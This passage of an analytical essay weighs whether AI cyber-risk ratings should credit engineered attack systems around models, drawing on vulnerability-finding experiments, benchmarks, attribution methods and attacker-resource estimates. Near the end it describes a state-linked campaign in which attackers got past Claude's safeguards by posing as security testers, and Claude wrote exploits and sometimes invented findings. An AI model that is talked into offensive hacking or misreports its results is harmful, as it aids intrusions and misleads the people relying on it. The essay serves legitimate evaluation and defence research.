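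Semgrep argues that Aisle's prompts had already pointed the models to the bugs. This criticism fits the OpenBSD test best, because Aisle had told the models to consider wraparound, while its FreeBSD hint was milder. But Semgrep's own comparison shows how much narrowing the search can matter, which is close to Fort's thesis. The comparison does not show that narrowing the search takes an expert, since a short program can divide a file into functions.

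Before Semgrep published, Fort's *System Over Model* had described a test in which models were not given the flawed function in isolation. Aisle wrote a simple scanner of about 1,700 lines that has a model examine every file in three steps. The model describes what the file does and where outside data enters, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. Aisle ran the scanner with six models on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Each model found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and two found it every time. In 18 runs on the repaired version, the scanner falsely reported this flaw once.

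The scanner result is better evidence for Fort's thesis than the first experiment. GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three runs when Aisle asked it directly, but in none of three runs inside the scanner. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the set-up.

The same result counts against the claim about months of work. Fort published the scanner a week after the first experiment, and the scans and tests took a weekend and under $100 in model fees. However, Fort's team had been building such systems for about a year and had put examples of common C flaws into the prompts. The scanner therefore already contained some expert work, which a person who downloads it now doesn't have to repeat.

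The scanner also left work for people. A scan of the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, produced hundreds of reports that passed the automatic review. Aisle examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports with the help of coding assistants, and several were real bugs. Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws, and did not report a successful test on the OpenBSD flaw.

An independent rerun supported a similar view of the scanner. For clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who sells a course on this kind of work ran the scanner with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. Both models seemed to miss the flaw the first time. On repeated runs, one model found it in 17 of 17 scans of the faulty file, and the other's finding survived review in 11 of 14 attempts. False reports were the lasting problem. The first run had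 approved 30 findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the FreeBSD flaw. Adding a check for whether an attacker could reach the suspected code reduced the 30 findings to 5, and in separate trials the check kept the FreeBSD flaw all five times. The whole project cost about $12.

Stronger public models needed even less specialized tooling. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Vidoc Security ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding assistant. Vidoc's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, at less than $30 per file scanned. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs but in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file attempts. The prompts and other details differed, so the comparison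 is loose, but it suggests a standard harness can be enough to turn a failure into a success.

None of Aisle's experiments had a model write a working exploit. Mythos had written one for FreeBSD. Its attack code took more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so the model split the code across 15 network requests. When Aisle described this problem to the smaller models, none proposed that solution, though some proposed other approaches that Aisle did not test. Exploit writing may depend much more on the model. In an experiment with Firefox, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

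Aisle has an obvious interest in the claim that models are interchangeable. In a later post, Fort said that governments and companies could lose access to a restricted American model overnight, and offered Aisle's system as an alternative they could run on their own computers. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the model. Neither interest makes the data wrong. Aisle published its transcripts and its scanner, and clearbluejar's rerun confirmed that small models can find the FreeBSD flaw. But one fairly simple flaw is not enough to support the broader claim that the system matters more than the model.

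The second premise is therefore sometimes true, but a rater cannot assume it just because an expert built the harness. It describes BugBuster's fuzzing fairly well, but not a flaw that a public model finds in a coding assistant, even if experts found it first with an elaborate system.

### Premise 3: nobody can reproduce or compare the results

The AI Cyber Challenge again gives this premise some support at first. All seven finalists published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year later. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organisers have since shut down. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The components were also so tightly coupled that nobody could test the best part of one system in another.

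Comparing models is even harder, because a team may tune its system's instructions and checks for one company's model. A rival model may then do badly in that system for reasons unrelated to its security skills. A rater who compared a score from that system with another model's score in a standard harness would be comparing the engineers as well as the models. For this reason, the final scores of the AI Cyber Challenge can't be used to rank models.

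These are practical obstacles, though, and researchers have already removed some of them. Four of the seven teams released a version of their system that runs locally, or instructions for running it that way. Chin and colleagues built a common framework that gives each system the same targets and a fixed dollar budget, and moved Atlantis to it. Atlantis then found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them high severity. Such a framework also lets researchers keep a system fixed and change only the model.

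Plain tests can also be hard to reproduce. The apparent misses that clearbluejar saw disappeared when the researcher repeated the runs. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of a simple scanner, found that a single run recovered on average only 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found over four runs. A rater who accepted only perfectly repeatable results would have to reject plain tests too. It is better to repeat the tests and report the success rate, which also works for engineered systems, although they cost more to run.

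### The conclusion: engineered results should not count

A result that fits premises 2 and 3 can still be relevant to a rating, because a rating, unlike a ranking, is a judgment of whether a model reaches a stated level of danger. Suppose one team, after a year of work, uses a model to produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems. Nobody else can run the team's system, and nobody knows how other models would do in it. The result still shows that the model and the team's system can together produce such exploits. A rater who had found the model harmless in a chat window would need to know that.

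Dependence on experts also does not make the model unimportant, because the same team might have failed with a weaker one.

Excluding all engineered results would also create a bad incentive. A developer could keep a model's rating low by testing it in a simple harness and setting aside whatever more capable testers found. Some would do this without intending to mislead, because simple tests are cheaper.

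The argument does at least show that an engineered score is not directly comparable with a score from a standard harness. A rater should not add the two together or present either as the model's unaided ability. The rater also needs to know how much expert work went into the result and whether others must repeat that work. A system that only its builders can operate is weaker evidence of widespread danger than a scanner anyone can download.

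### Would old open-weight models earn high ratings?

Some evidence supports the argument from consequences. Simecek and colleagues tested ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, in the same scanner on 95 real flaws from eight projects. Over four runs, each model found between 38 and 65 flaws. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62. GPT-OSS-20b, which clearbluejar calls ancient by AI standards, found 40. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66.

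Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* provides narrower evidence for the same view. It reports that an open-weight model costing $4.29 a run beat Mythos at finding one class of flaw, in which a program lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. However, Semgrep scored the two models by different methods, and Mythos ran in a product designed to look for many kinds of flaw, so the result is weak evidence about the models' general strength.

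One could argue that if such results count, nearly every competent model will receive the highest risk rating. The ratings would no longer distinguish a dangerous new model from an old one, and developers would have to restrict models that people have used for years without disaster.

The evidence so far would not lead to that outcome. The scanner in the study by Simecek and colleagues received the names of the files that contained each flaw, with a median of 911 lines of code to read. Nobody checked how many of its other reports were false. The median model found 31 per cent of the flaws in C, the language of much critical infrastructure, compared with 81 per cent in JavaScript. Aisle's own systems had already discovered all the flaws, so the sample leaves out any that AI systems of this kind cannot find. The researchers all had ties to Aisle and describe the benchmark as vendor-constructed.

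Above all, the models only had to rediscover a known flaw in a named file, not exploit it. That falls short of OpenAI's High and Critical levels, so a rater could count these results in full and still give the models a low rating.

A future system might do more with an old model. If somebody used a 2025 open-weight model to break into well-defended networks, a high rating would be surprising but correct. Defenders would learn from the rating that attackers could already obtain this ability, and that they should not wait for the next model before fixing their software. The rating would be correct even though nobody could withdraw the old model.

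Counting engineered performance leads to absurd ratings only if a rater credits the model with everything the system around it does. Under that rule, a useless model attached to the fuzzer that found 34 flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge would get credit for all of them. A rater can avoid this mistake by also testing the system without the model, or with a much weaker one.

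## Separating the model's contribution from the system's

Putting a weaker model into an engineered system shows how much the result depends on the model. A crossed comparison, which runs several models in several harnesses on the same tasks and scores every pairing, also shows how much the result depends on the system.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They give the share of 100 test flaws that each pairing manages to exploit.

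| | Standard harness | Engineered system | Gain from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| New model | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Gain from the new model | 25 points | 40 points | |

Going from the old model in a standard harness to the new model in the engineered system raises the score by 75 points. The model's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. If the tester changes the model first, the new model adds 25 points and the engineered system then adds 50. If the tester changes the harness first, the engineered system adds 35 points and the new model then adds 40. The model's developer could truthfully claim 40 points and the system's builder 50, for a total of 90, although the score rose by only 75.

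The surplus of 15 points is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both things change:

*interaction = 80 − 30 − 40 + 5 = 15*

If the two improvements added up, the new model in the engineered system would score 5 + 25 + 35 = 65 per cent. It scores 80, perhaps because the system includes a debugger that only the new model can use well. In that case, taking away either the debugger or the new model would remove the extra 15 points, so they can't be credited to either one alone.

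The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of adding them. The model gets (25 + 40) / 2 = 32.5 points and the system gets (35 + 50) / 2 = 42.5, which together make 75. Each gets what it adds alone plus half of the interaction. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention about fairness that no experiment could disprove.

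The interaction also depends on the scale. The engineered system increases the new model's advantage in percentage points but reduces it in odds (successes divided by failures). The new model multiplies the odds of success by about 8.1 in the standard harness but by only 6 in the engineered system. Odds are often the better scale when scores approach 0 or 100 per cent, where they have little room left to change.

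*Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, shows how the order of changes affects the credit each one gets. It describes improving a system for CyberGym, a set of about 1,500 known flaws in open-source software. The system gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. On a development set of 50 tasks, the company first replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5, which raised the success rate from about 22 to 30 per cent. It then told the model how its inputs were judged (38 per cent), let it add debugging code and recompile the program (41), gave that job to a separate agent (48), and let the main agent delegate small jobs to others (51). The finished system reached about 53 per cent.

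By this count, changing the model added 8 points, or four tasks, and the engineering added most of the rest. But the company changed the model first, when the system could make little use of it. Running the finished system with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much the better model adds to that system. Without that run, the company's claim that improvements in models and systems are additive is only an assumption.

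### GPT-5 inside and outside XBOW's platform

The best-known dispute over a model's hidden hacking ability concerns GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported tests on simulated networks that gave the model a Linux computer with standard attack tools and a harness for running commands. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 had 30 attempts at each scenario and solved none without hints, about the same as its predecessor, o3.

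Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported very different results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. XBOW sells an automated system that attacks websites, with their owners' permission, to find weaknesses. The system passed 55 per cent of an internal benchmark with a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models, and 79 per cent with GPT-5. With GPT-5 it also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time, and its false-positive rate for one type of flaw fell from 18 per cent to zero.

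De Moor and Ziegler credit the platform with unlocking the model's dormant ability. However, the platform was in place both before and after the model changed, so the 24-point gain reflects the effect of a new model inside an engineered system. To measure what the platform adds, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 in a standard harness on the same tasks. XBOW (2026) later explained that it does not evaluate models in isolation.

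OpenAI's result can't fill that cell, because OpenAI used different tasks and compared GPT-5 with o3, not with XBOW's earlier mix. The same system card includes results from the evaluation company Pattern Labs, which did find GPT-5 better than o3 at hacking. With methods meant to get the most out of the model, GPT-5 solved 8 of 14 medium challenges but none of the 4 hard ones. The choice of tasks therefore probably explains some of the difference between OpenAI's and XBOW's results.

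A later paper, *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), comes closer to the missing measurement. It tested GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's general coding assistant, on 104 web-hacking challenges that XBOW had published. GPT-5 solved an average of 67.3 per cent over two passes, so it evidently had considerable skill at web hacking without a specialised platform.

Dhakal and colleagues compared this result with the published score of MAPTA, an engineered system with separate agents for coordinating, attacking and checking. MAPTA had solved 76.9 per cent of the targets with GPT-5, an advantage of 9.6 points. Another system, PentestGPT V2, had an advantage of 5.2 points with GPT-5.2. Both advantages are rough figures because the researchers did not rerun the engineered systems and had to repair about 40 of the targets before testing.

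The choice of standard harness changes the answer even more. GPT-5 averaged 53.4 per cent in OpenCode and 50.0 per cent in Pi, another coding assistant, so MAPTA's lead over them would be 23.5 or 26.9 points. A company could therefore make its system look valuable just by choosing a weak baseline. Adding security instructions to Codex lowered its average to 58.7 or 61.5 per cent, depending on the version.

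### Where the system makes most of the difference

Attacks on whole networks give the strongest evidence for the engineers' contribution. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, where an attacker has to pass through several machines to reach a valuable one. Claude Sonnet 4 first attacked them by writing shell commands, using a prompt that a security expert helped write. In five attempts per network, it reached a valuable target in only 3 of the 40.

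Incalmo puts a layer between the model and the network. The model chooses among five kinds of task: scanning, moving to another computer, searching for information, gaining greater privileges and copying data out. Conventional programs then carry out the task using a library of exploits for known flaws. With this layer, Sonnet 4 reached a valuable target in 37 of the 40 networks.

Changing the model mattered much less than adding Incalmo. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on between six and nine. The best model using shell commands without Incalmo succeeded on two. In a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small model Haiku 3.5 copied every database through Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 copied a single file without it.

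Singer and colleagues also removed parts of the system. When they replaced the five kinds of task with 19 simpler actions, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Without access to a map of possible attack routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Sonnet 3.5 could take over some of the five kinds of task one at a time and still succeed, but when it had to carry out all five itself, it failed on all three networks tested.

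The exploits and reliable execution thus came mostly from Incalmo. It is less clear how much planning the model contributed. Caldera, a conventional attack tool with over 1,000 actions and no language model, largely failed on the same ten networks, but it also differs from Incalmo in other ways. A simple script choosing tasks inside Incalmo would be a better control. All ten models are older than GPT-5, so a current model might do much better with shell commands alone, which would reduce the system's measured contribution.

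### How the choice of flaw changes the answer

In reruns of Aisle's published scanner, the choice of model had a smaller effect on finding the FreeBSD flaw, but the effect grew with harder flaws. In Fort's test, Qwen3 32B found the FreeBSD flaw in only one of three runs, fewer than the smaller GPT-OSS-20b. Three runs are too few to distinguish the better models, because a model that finds the flaw two thirds of the time has a 30 per cent chance of finding it in all three.

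GPT-5.4 found one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all three runs, while its two smaller versions each found it in one. There were other OpenSSL flaws that no model found. When all the models find a flaw, or none does, the choice of model makes no visible difference, and such results are little evidence of how strong the models are. In Vidoc Security's own set-up, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 similarly achieved equal results on four of five pieces of software, but GPT-5.4 never found the OpenBSD flaw that Opus 4.6 reproduced every time.

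The independent rerun by clearbluejar includes a small comparison of false reports from two models, each with and without an added reachability check. The check cut the approved findings from 30 to 5 with Gemma 4 31B and from 21 to 4 with GPT-OSS-20b. It removed more findings for Gemma, 25 against 17, so there is an interaction in absolute numbers. The interaction nearly disappears in proportional terms, because the check removed 83 per cent of Gemma's findings and 81 per cent of GPT-OSS-20b's. The check seems to reject about four fifths of what either model reports, which makes it a contribution of the system that would probably carry over to similar models.

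### Models and harnesses that suit each other

Security tests in standard harnesses show much larger interactions between model and harness. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* covers 257 hacking challenges and reports results for most pairings of its models with a group of general coding assistants. Each pairing had three attempts at each challenge, and the best attempt counted.

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
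|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 26.2% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.6% | 41.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Opus 4.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro by 20.6 points in OpenCode but loses by 15.5 in Gemini CLI, Google's assistant. Changing the harness therefore shifts the gap between the two models by 36.1 points. On these figures, which model is the better hacker depends on the harness.

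A Shapley split between model and harness would hide how much the effect of each depends on the other. Going from Gemini 3 Pro in OpenCode to Opus 4.6 in Gemini CLI raises the score by 10 points, and the split assigns about 2.5 of those points to the model and 7.5 to the harness. Each figure is the average of a large gain and a large loss, so a rater who uses such a split should also publish the scores for all four combinations of model and harness.

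The harness's effect also depends on the kind of challenge. For finding flaws in source code, Opus 4.6 scored 49.4 per cent in Claude Code but only 15.1 in OpenCode and 12.3 in Gemini CLI. On web challenges, it scored between 38.7 and 41.9 per cent in all three harnesses.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's success can depend on its harness, even when every harness has the same attack tools. The models had to turn a known flaw in an operating system's kernel into a building block for an exploit, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of memory. Given an example input that triggered the flaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 19 of 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode. On the 20 Windows tasks, its results were about the same in both harnesses, with 5 successes in Claude Code and 6 in OpenCode.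 The weaker Haiku 4.5 did not benefit from Claude Code on Linux, solving no tasks there and 2 in OpenCode.

Each pairing ran only once, and scores can vary considerably by chance. When Jang and colleagues repeated the Linux test five times with GPT-5.4 in Codex, it solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run. Sonnet's nine-task difference is larger than that five-task range, but Haiku's two-task difference could easily be luck.

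A model's success at repairing flaws also depends on the harness. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, tested the model on 200 tasks and found that it rose from the middle of the ranking to the top when the coding assistant Cursor replaced Claude Code. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that performance in attack-and-defence contests varies by up to 2.6 times, depending on how well the model and harness match. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, conclude that testers should compare pairs of model and harness, because a model's name alone leaves out too much.

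### Are standard harnesses catching up?

Google's Project Naptime showed in 2024 how much a basic test could understate a model's abilities. Its researchers gave language models a code browser, a debugger and repeated attempts, which raised the top score on one set of memory-error tests from 5 to 100 per cent. Ordinary coding assistants now offer most of these aids, so an engineered system has to add something more to outperform them.

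On web hacking, newer models have raised scores by more than the engineered systems had. In the experiment by Dhakal and colleagues, unmodified Codex scored 67.3 per cent with GPT-5, 79.8 with GPT-5.2 and 92.3 with GPT-5.5. The last score is slightly above the 91 per cent that PentestGPT V2 had reached with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 of the 104 challenges, or 86 per cent, within the $0.75 allowed for GPT-5. Axios reported that scores on OpenAI's own hacking exercises rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI pointed to models' growing ability to work alone for long periods.

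Repairs of flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge can also be compared over time. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports how many of the same 63 flaws were repaired by ten pairings of coding assistants with five newer models. Claude Code with a 2025 model had repaired 33. In early 2026, the best pairing repaired about 45 and the weakest about 36. GitHub's Copilot ran all five models, so the team could separate the effect of the model from that of the assistant. Changing the assistant usually altered the result by only a few repairs, less than changing the model did.

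Results from rerunning the competition systems are harder to interpret. When Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to their common framework, two of its three parts lost the tools that work out mathematically which input reaches a given piece of code, and the third lost its backup fuzzers. If the moved version did better with a 2026 model than Atlantis did in the final, the new model would also have made up for the missing parts. If it did worse, the cause might be the missing parts rather than the model. Running the moved version with both the 2025 and the 2026 models would isolate the model's effect.

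CyberGym has the longest public record of both kinds of score. The table compares a leading model, as its developer tested it, with a leading engineered system.

| Period | Leading model | Engineered system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 28% | depthfirst, 53% | 25 points |
| Soon afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | depthfirst, 53% | 3 points |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 83.1% | Microsoft, 88.45% | 5.4 points |
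| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.5% | TrendAI, 97.0% | 12.5 points |

One new model quickly removed nearly all of depthfirst's lead. The gap widened again as security companies built systems around the newer models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one such system, with more than 100 specialised agents that use several models, and GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* gives the Mythos score for comparison. In August, the security company TrendAI listed six engineered systems above 90 per cent. These systems may use different models from those in the second column, so the gaps can't be attributed to engineering alone.

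Some of the renewed lead may also come from tuning systems to CyberGym. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that it is no longer a good measure, because some of the remaining failures come from faulty descriptions or from inputs that trigger a different flaw, and because builders optimise their systems for a fixed public set of tasks. The company therefore doubts that a difference between 90 and 95 per cent means much. It has an interest in playing down a ranking that rivals lead, but the objection is sound. The difference between 84.5 and 97 per cent is harder to dismiss, though it too covers only flaws that have been described to the system.

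Evidence from outside security is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, found that on software repair tasks the older GPT-4o scored from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. Converted to odds, the gap between the highest and lowest scores also narrows, from a factor of about 2.1 to 1.3, so the higher scores alone do not explain the narrowing. However, the Opus comparison covers only three harnesses, which would also narrow the range.

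*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found the opposite with general research questions, although it had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The strongest Anthropic model tested, Opus 4.7, gained the most from elaborate harnesses on the harder questions, with a difference of up to 28 points. A strong model may be better able to use what a complex harness offers, as in the invented example above.

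*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested each of three strong open-weight models with each of three general-purpose harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7 per cent of the variation in success, the choice of harness 0.3 per cent, and the task itself 32 per cent. The model mattered more than the harness in this test, but these shares depend on which models and harnesses are included. Adding a chat window without tools would raise the harness's share, and adding a very weak model would raise the model's.

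Engineered systems may keep their lead longest on code that people and machines have already searched thoroughly. In August 2026, Aisle reported six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after curl's maintainer had said publicly that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. The maintainers confirmed all six and rated them low in severity. This is better evidence than a benchmark with known answers, although the systems may have used different models and searched for different lengths of time. It suggests that standard set-ups can catch up with engineered systems on public tests and still miss flaws in real software.

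### Empty cells and chosen tasks

Few published comparisons test every combination of model and harness. Companies that sell engineered systems usually report results for their system with the newest model but not for the same model in a good standard harness. TrendAI, for instance, claims that engineering accounts for all the differences between the top CyberGym systems because the leading ones share the same frontier models. Testing this claim would require running one model in all of those systems and in a coding assistant.

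Model developers tend to test a new model in their own harness and seldom in an outside company's system. Outsiders cannot always run the missing test themselves. Fort could not include Mythos among the models in Aisle's scanner when only invited organisations had access to it. Safeguards can also block a test. Singer and colleagues could not run OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 in Incalmo because the public service refused to carry out attacks. As a result, often only the developer could test the newest model in the best system, which is the combination that matters most for a rating.

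Other gaps exist because testing every combination is expensive and slow. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, would take 18,000 attempts. That could cost $270,000 and take 937 days if the attempts ran one after another. They instead tested one model on all the networks and the other models on ten. This was reasonable, but it leaves the model's effect on the other 30 networks unknown.

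The tasks in the remaining cells often come from someone with an interest in the result. In the invented example, a company could publish only the 40 flaws that its system exploits with the old model. If the system also exploits all 40 with the new model, replacing the model would seem to make no difference, although it doubles the score over the full 100 flaws. The model's developer could instead exaggerate the difference by publishing only flaws that the system missed with the old model.

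Fort's OpenSSL test involved a choice of this kind. Aisle tried the scanner on 15 flaws it had discovered earlier, found that the scanner reliably detected a handful, and gave detailed results for the one that the models detected most reliably. Fort disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the table of successes would overestimate what small models can do in that system.

Contaminated tasks also distort the comparison. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) found that leftover files and memorized repairs had inflated some coding assistants' scores on security tasks. A model that has memorized the official repair scores well in every harness, so the table may overstate the model's skill. If one harness exposes leftover files and another hides them, the table shows a harness effect that would disappear on new software. Using new tasks and a tester who sells neither the model nor the system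 would remove most of these problems.

### What attribution can settle

A complete table is enough to assign credit to the model and the system, once people agree on a starting point and a rule for dividing the interaction. Three of the cells can also be used to forecast the fourth. Suppose the builders of the engineered system have not yet tried the new model, so the 80 per cent cell is empty. Adding the gains from the other three cells gives a forecast of 65 per cent, and multiplying the odds gives 84 per cent. The true figure lies between the two. With either forecast, a rater who had seen the new model only in a standard harness, where it scored 30 per cent, would know to expect a much higher score in the engineered system.

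Such forecasts fail when a model and harness work poorly together. Adding the gains from the other three pairings in Wiz's test gives a forecast of 62.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 in Gemini CLI, but the actual score was 26.2 per cent. Forecasts should be more reliable within one family of models, where the new model is likely to work with the same tools and instructions. Even then, someone should test the missing pairing as soon as possible.

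Attribution does not measure how dangerous the combination is. In the worked example, the model's Shapley share is 32.5 points, but no attacker would see that figure in practice. With the new model, an attacker who has the engineered system exploits 80 per cent of the flaws, and one who has only the standard harness exploits 30 per cent. If the split were 10 points to the model and 65 to the system, the first attacker would still exploit 80 per cent. The danger depends on which attackers can obtain or build such a system.

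## The case from well-resourced attackers

States are among the attackers most able to build an engineered system, and the second position in the dispute starts with them. Its argument is:

1. The threat model behind a cyber risk rating includes states.
2. A state can put expert staff to work for months on a system around the model.
3. A rating should reflect what the attackers in its threat model could achieve.
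4. A rating should therefore assume this engineering.

The first two premises are factual claims, and the third is a view about what ratings are for. None of them specifies how much expert engineering a rating should assume, so someone who accepts all three still has to decide that.

### Whether threat models include states

The first premise is not true of every developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones. Amazon's threshold, for example, refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with about an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. The Forum suggests that state-level groups may get less immediate value from AI tools, but also considers them capable of great harm.

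Other thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical conditions, describe an outcome without specifying an attacker. One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Any attacker's success would meet such a threshold, including a state's. But these thresholds set no limit on preparation, so the rater still has to choose a limit.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to write down the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires. It also advises them to consider attackers ranging from novices to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that often work for states. A developer who follows this advice has to include states among the attackers it considers or explain why it doesn't. If the explanation is good, the argument from well-resourced attackers does not apply to that developer's ratings.

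### How much a state can spend

Testing the second premise requires a numerical definition of "well-resourced". RAND, a US research organisation, provided numbers in a 2024 report on protecting model parameters from theft. The report sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also applies these categories to the theft of research ideas. Each category gives the approximate upper limit for a single operation.

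| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
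| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The argument is mainly about OC4 and OC5. An OC3 group also has experts and months to prepare, so the difference between a state and a large criminal group is smaller than the argument implies. OC4 operations are routine for the leading cyber powers, which RAND estimates can carry out more than 100 a year.

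Known engineered systems fit within the OC4 limits. The Atlantis report lists 46 authors. If all of them had worked on the system full-time for two years, which is very unlikely, they would have spent 92 person-years on it, compared with 100 for an OC4 operation. The team's computing and model credits for development were worth a fortieth of the OC4 budget.

A smaller project that employed ten engineers for six months, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $1.5 million, which is over the OC3 limit but only 15 per cent of the OC4 limit. Even a hobbyist could afford the model fees for a scanner as simple as Aisle's.

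A state can also spread the cost over many attacks. RAND points out that states maintain their tools and reuse them, so an additional attack costs much less than developing the capability did. A $5 million system used in 100 operations would add $50,000 to the cost of each. RAND also cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so $5 million would be at most 1.25 per cent of that spending.

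RAND designed its categories for break-ins, not software projects. The professions it lists include cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations, but not AI engineering, and some states may find good AI engineers harder to come by than money. Still, it is hard to dispute that states can afford such systems, though this doesn't show that they build them.

### The 2025 campaign run through Claude

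Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a system that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers had built a harness around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate copies of Claude, recorded progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. They connected Claude to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for this purpose. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use. To get past Claude's training against harmful behaviour, the attackers claimed to be employees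 of security companies running defensive tests.

Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack, which was between 1 and 14 per cent of the total working time.

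Claude also slowed the attackers down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is good evidence that a state-sponsored group will build a harness, but weaker evidence that it will spend months on one. Anthropic does not report how long the work took. It found that the attackers focused their development on connecting existing tools rather than creating new abilities. Their system therefore fell between a standard harness and the most elaborate engineered systems.

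### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Critics often say that outsiders cannot check the account. Anthropic did not name any victims, explain its evidence that a state was responsible, or give technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could have looked for in their own records. Its September 2026 report includes such traces for several groups, which makes those cases easier to verify.

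The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based its conclusion on the speed, number and pattern of requests, and does not explain whether the human share includes building the harness. Nor does the share of tactical work show how much the human or the model contributed to the result, because a person's five minutes choosing the right target may matter more than hours of automatic scanning.

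Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations. A handful of successes may be a good or a poor result, depending on how well the targets were defended. Anthropic sells AI, so it also has a commercial interest in concluding that defenders should use AI more. But the report embarrassed the company too, because the attackers had fooled its safeguards for a while.

Anthropic's data could also understate what states do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. A state with a very good system would have a strong reason not to run it on an American company's servers.

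### State-linked groups in 2026

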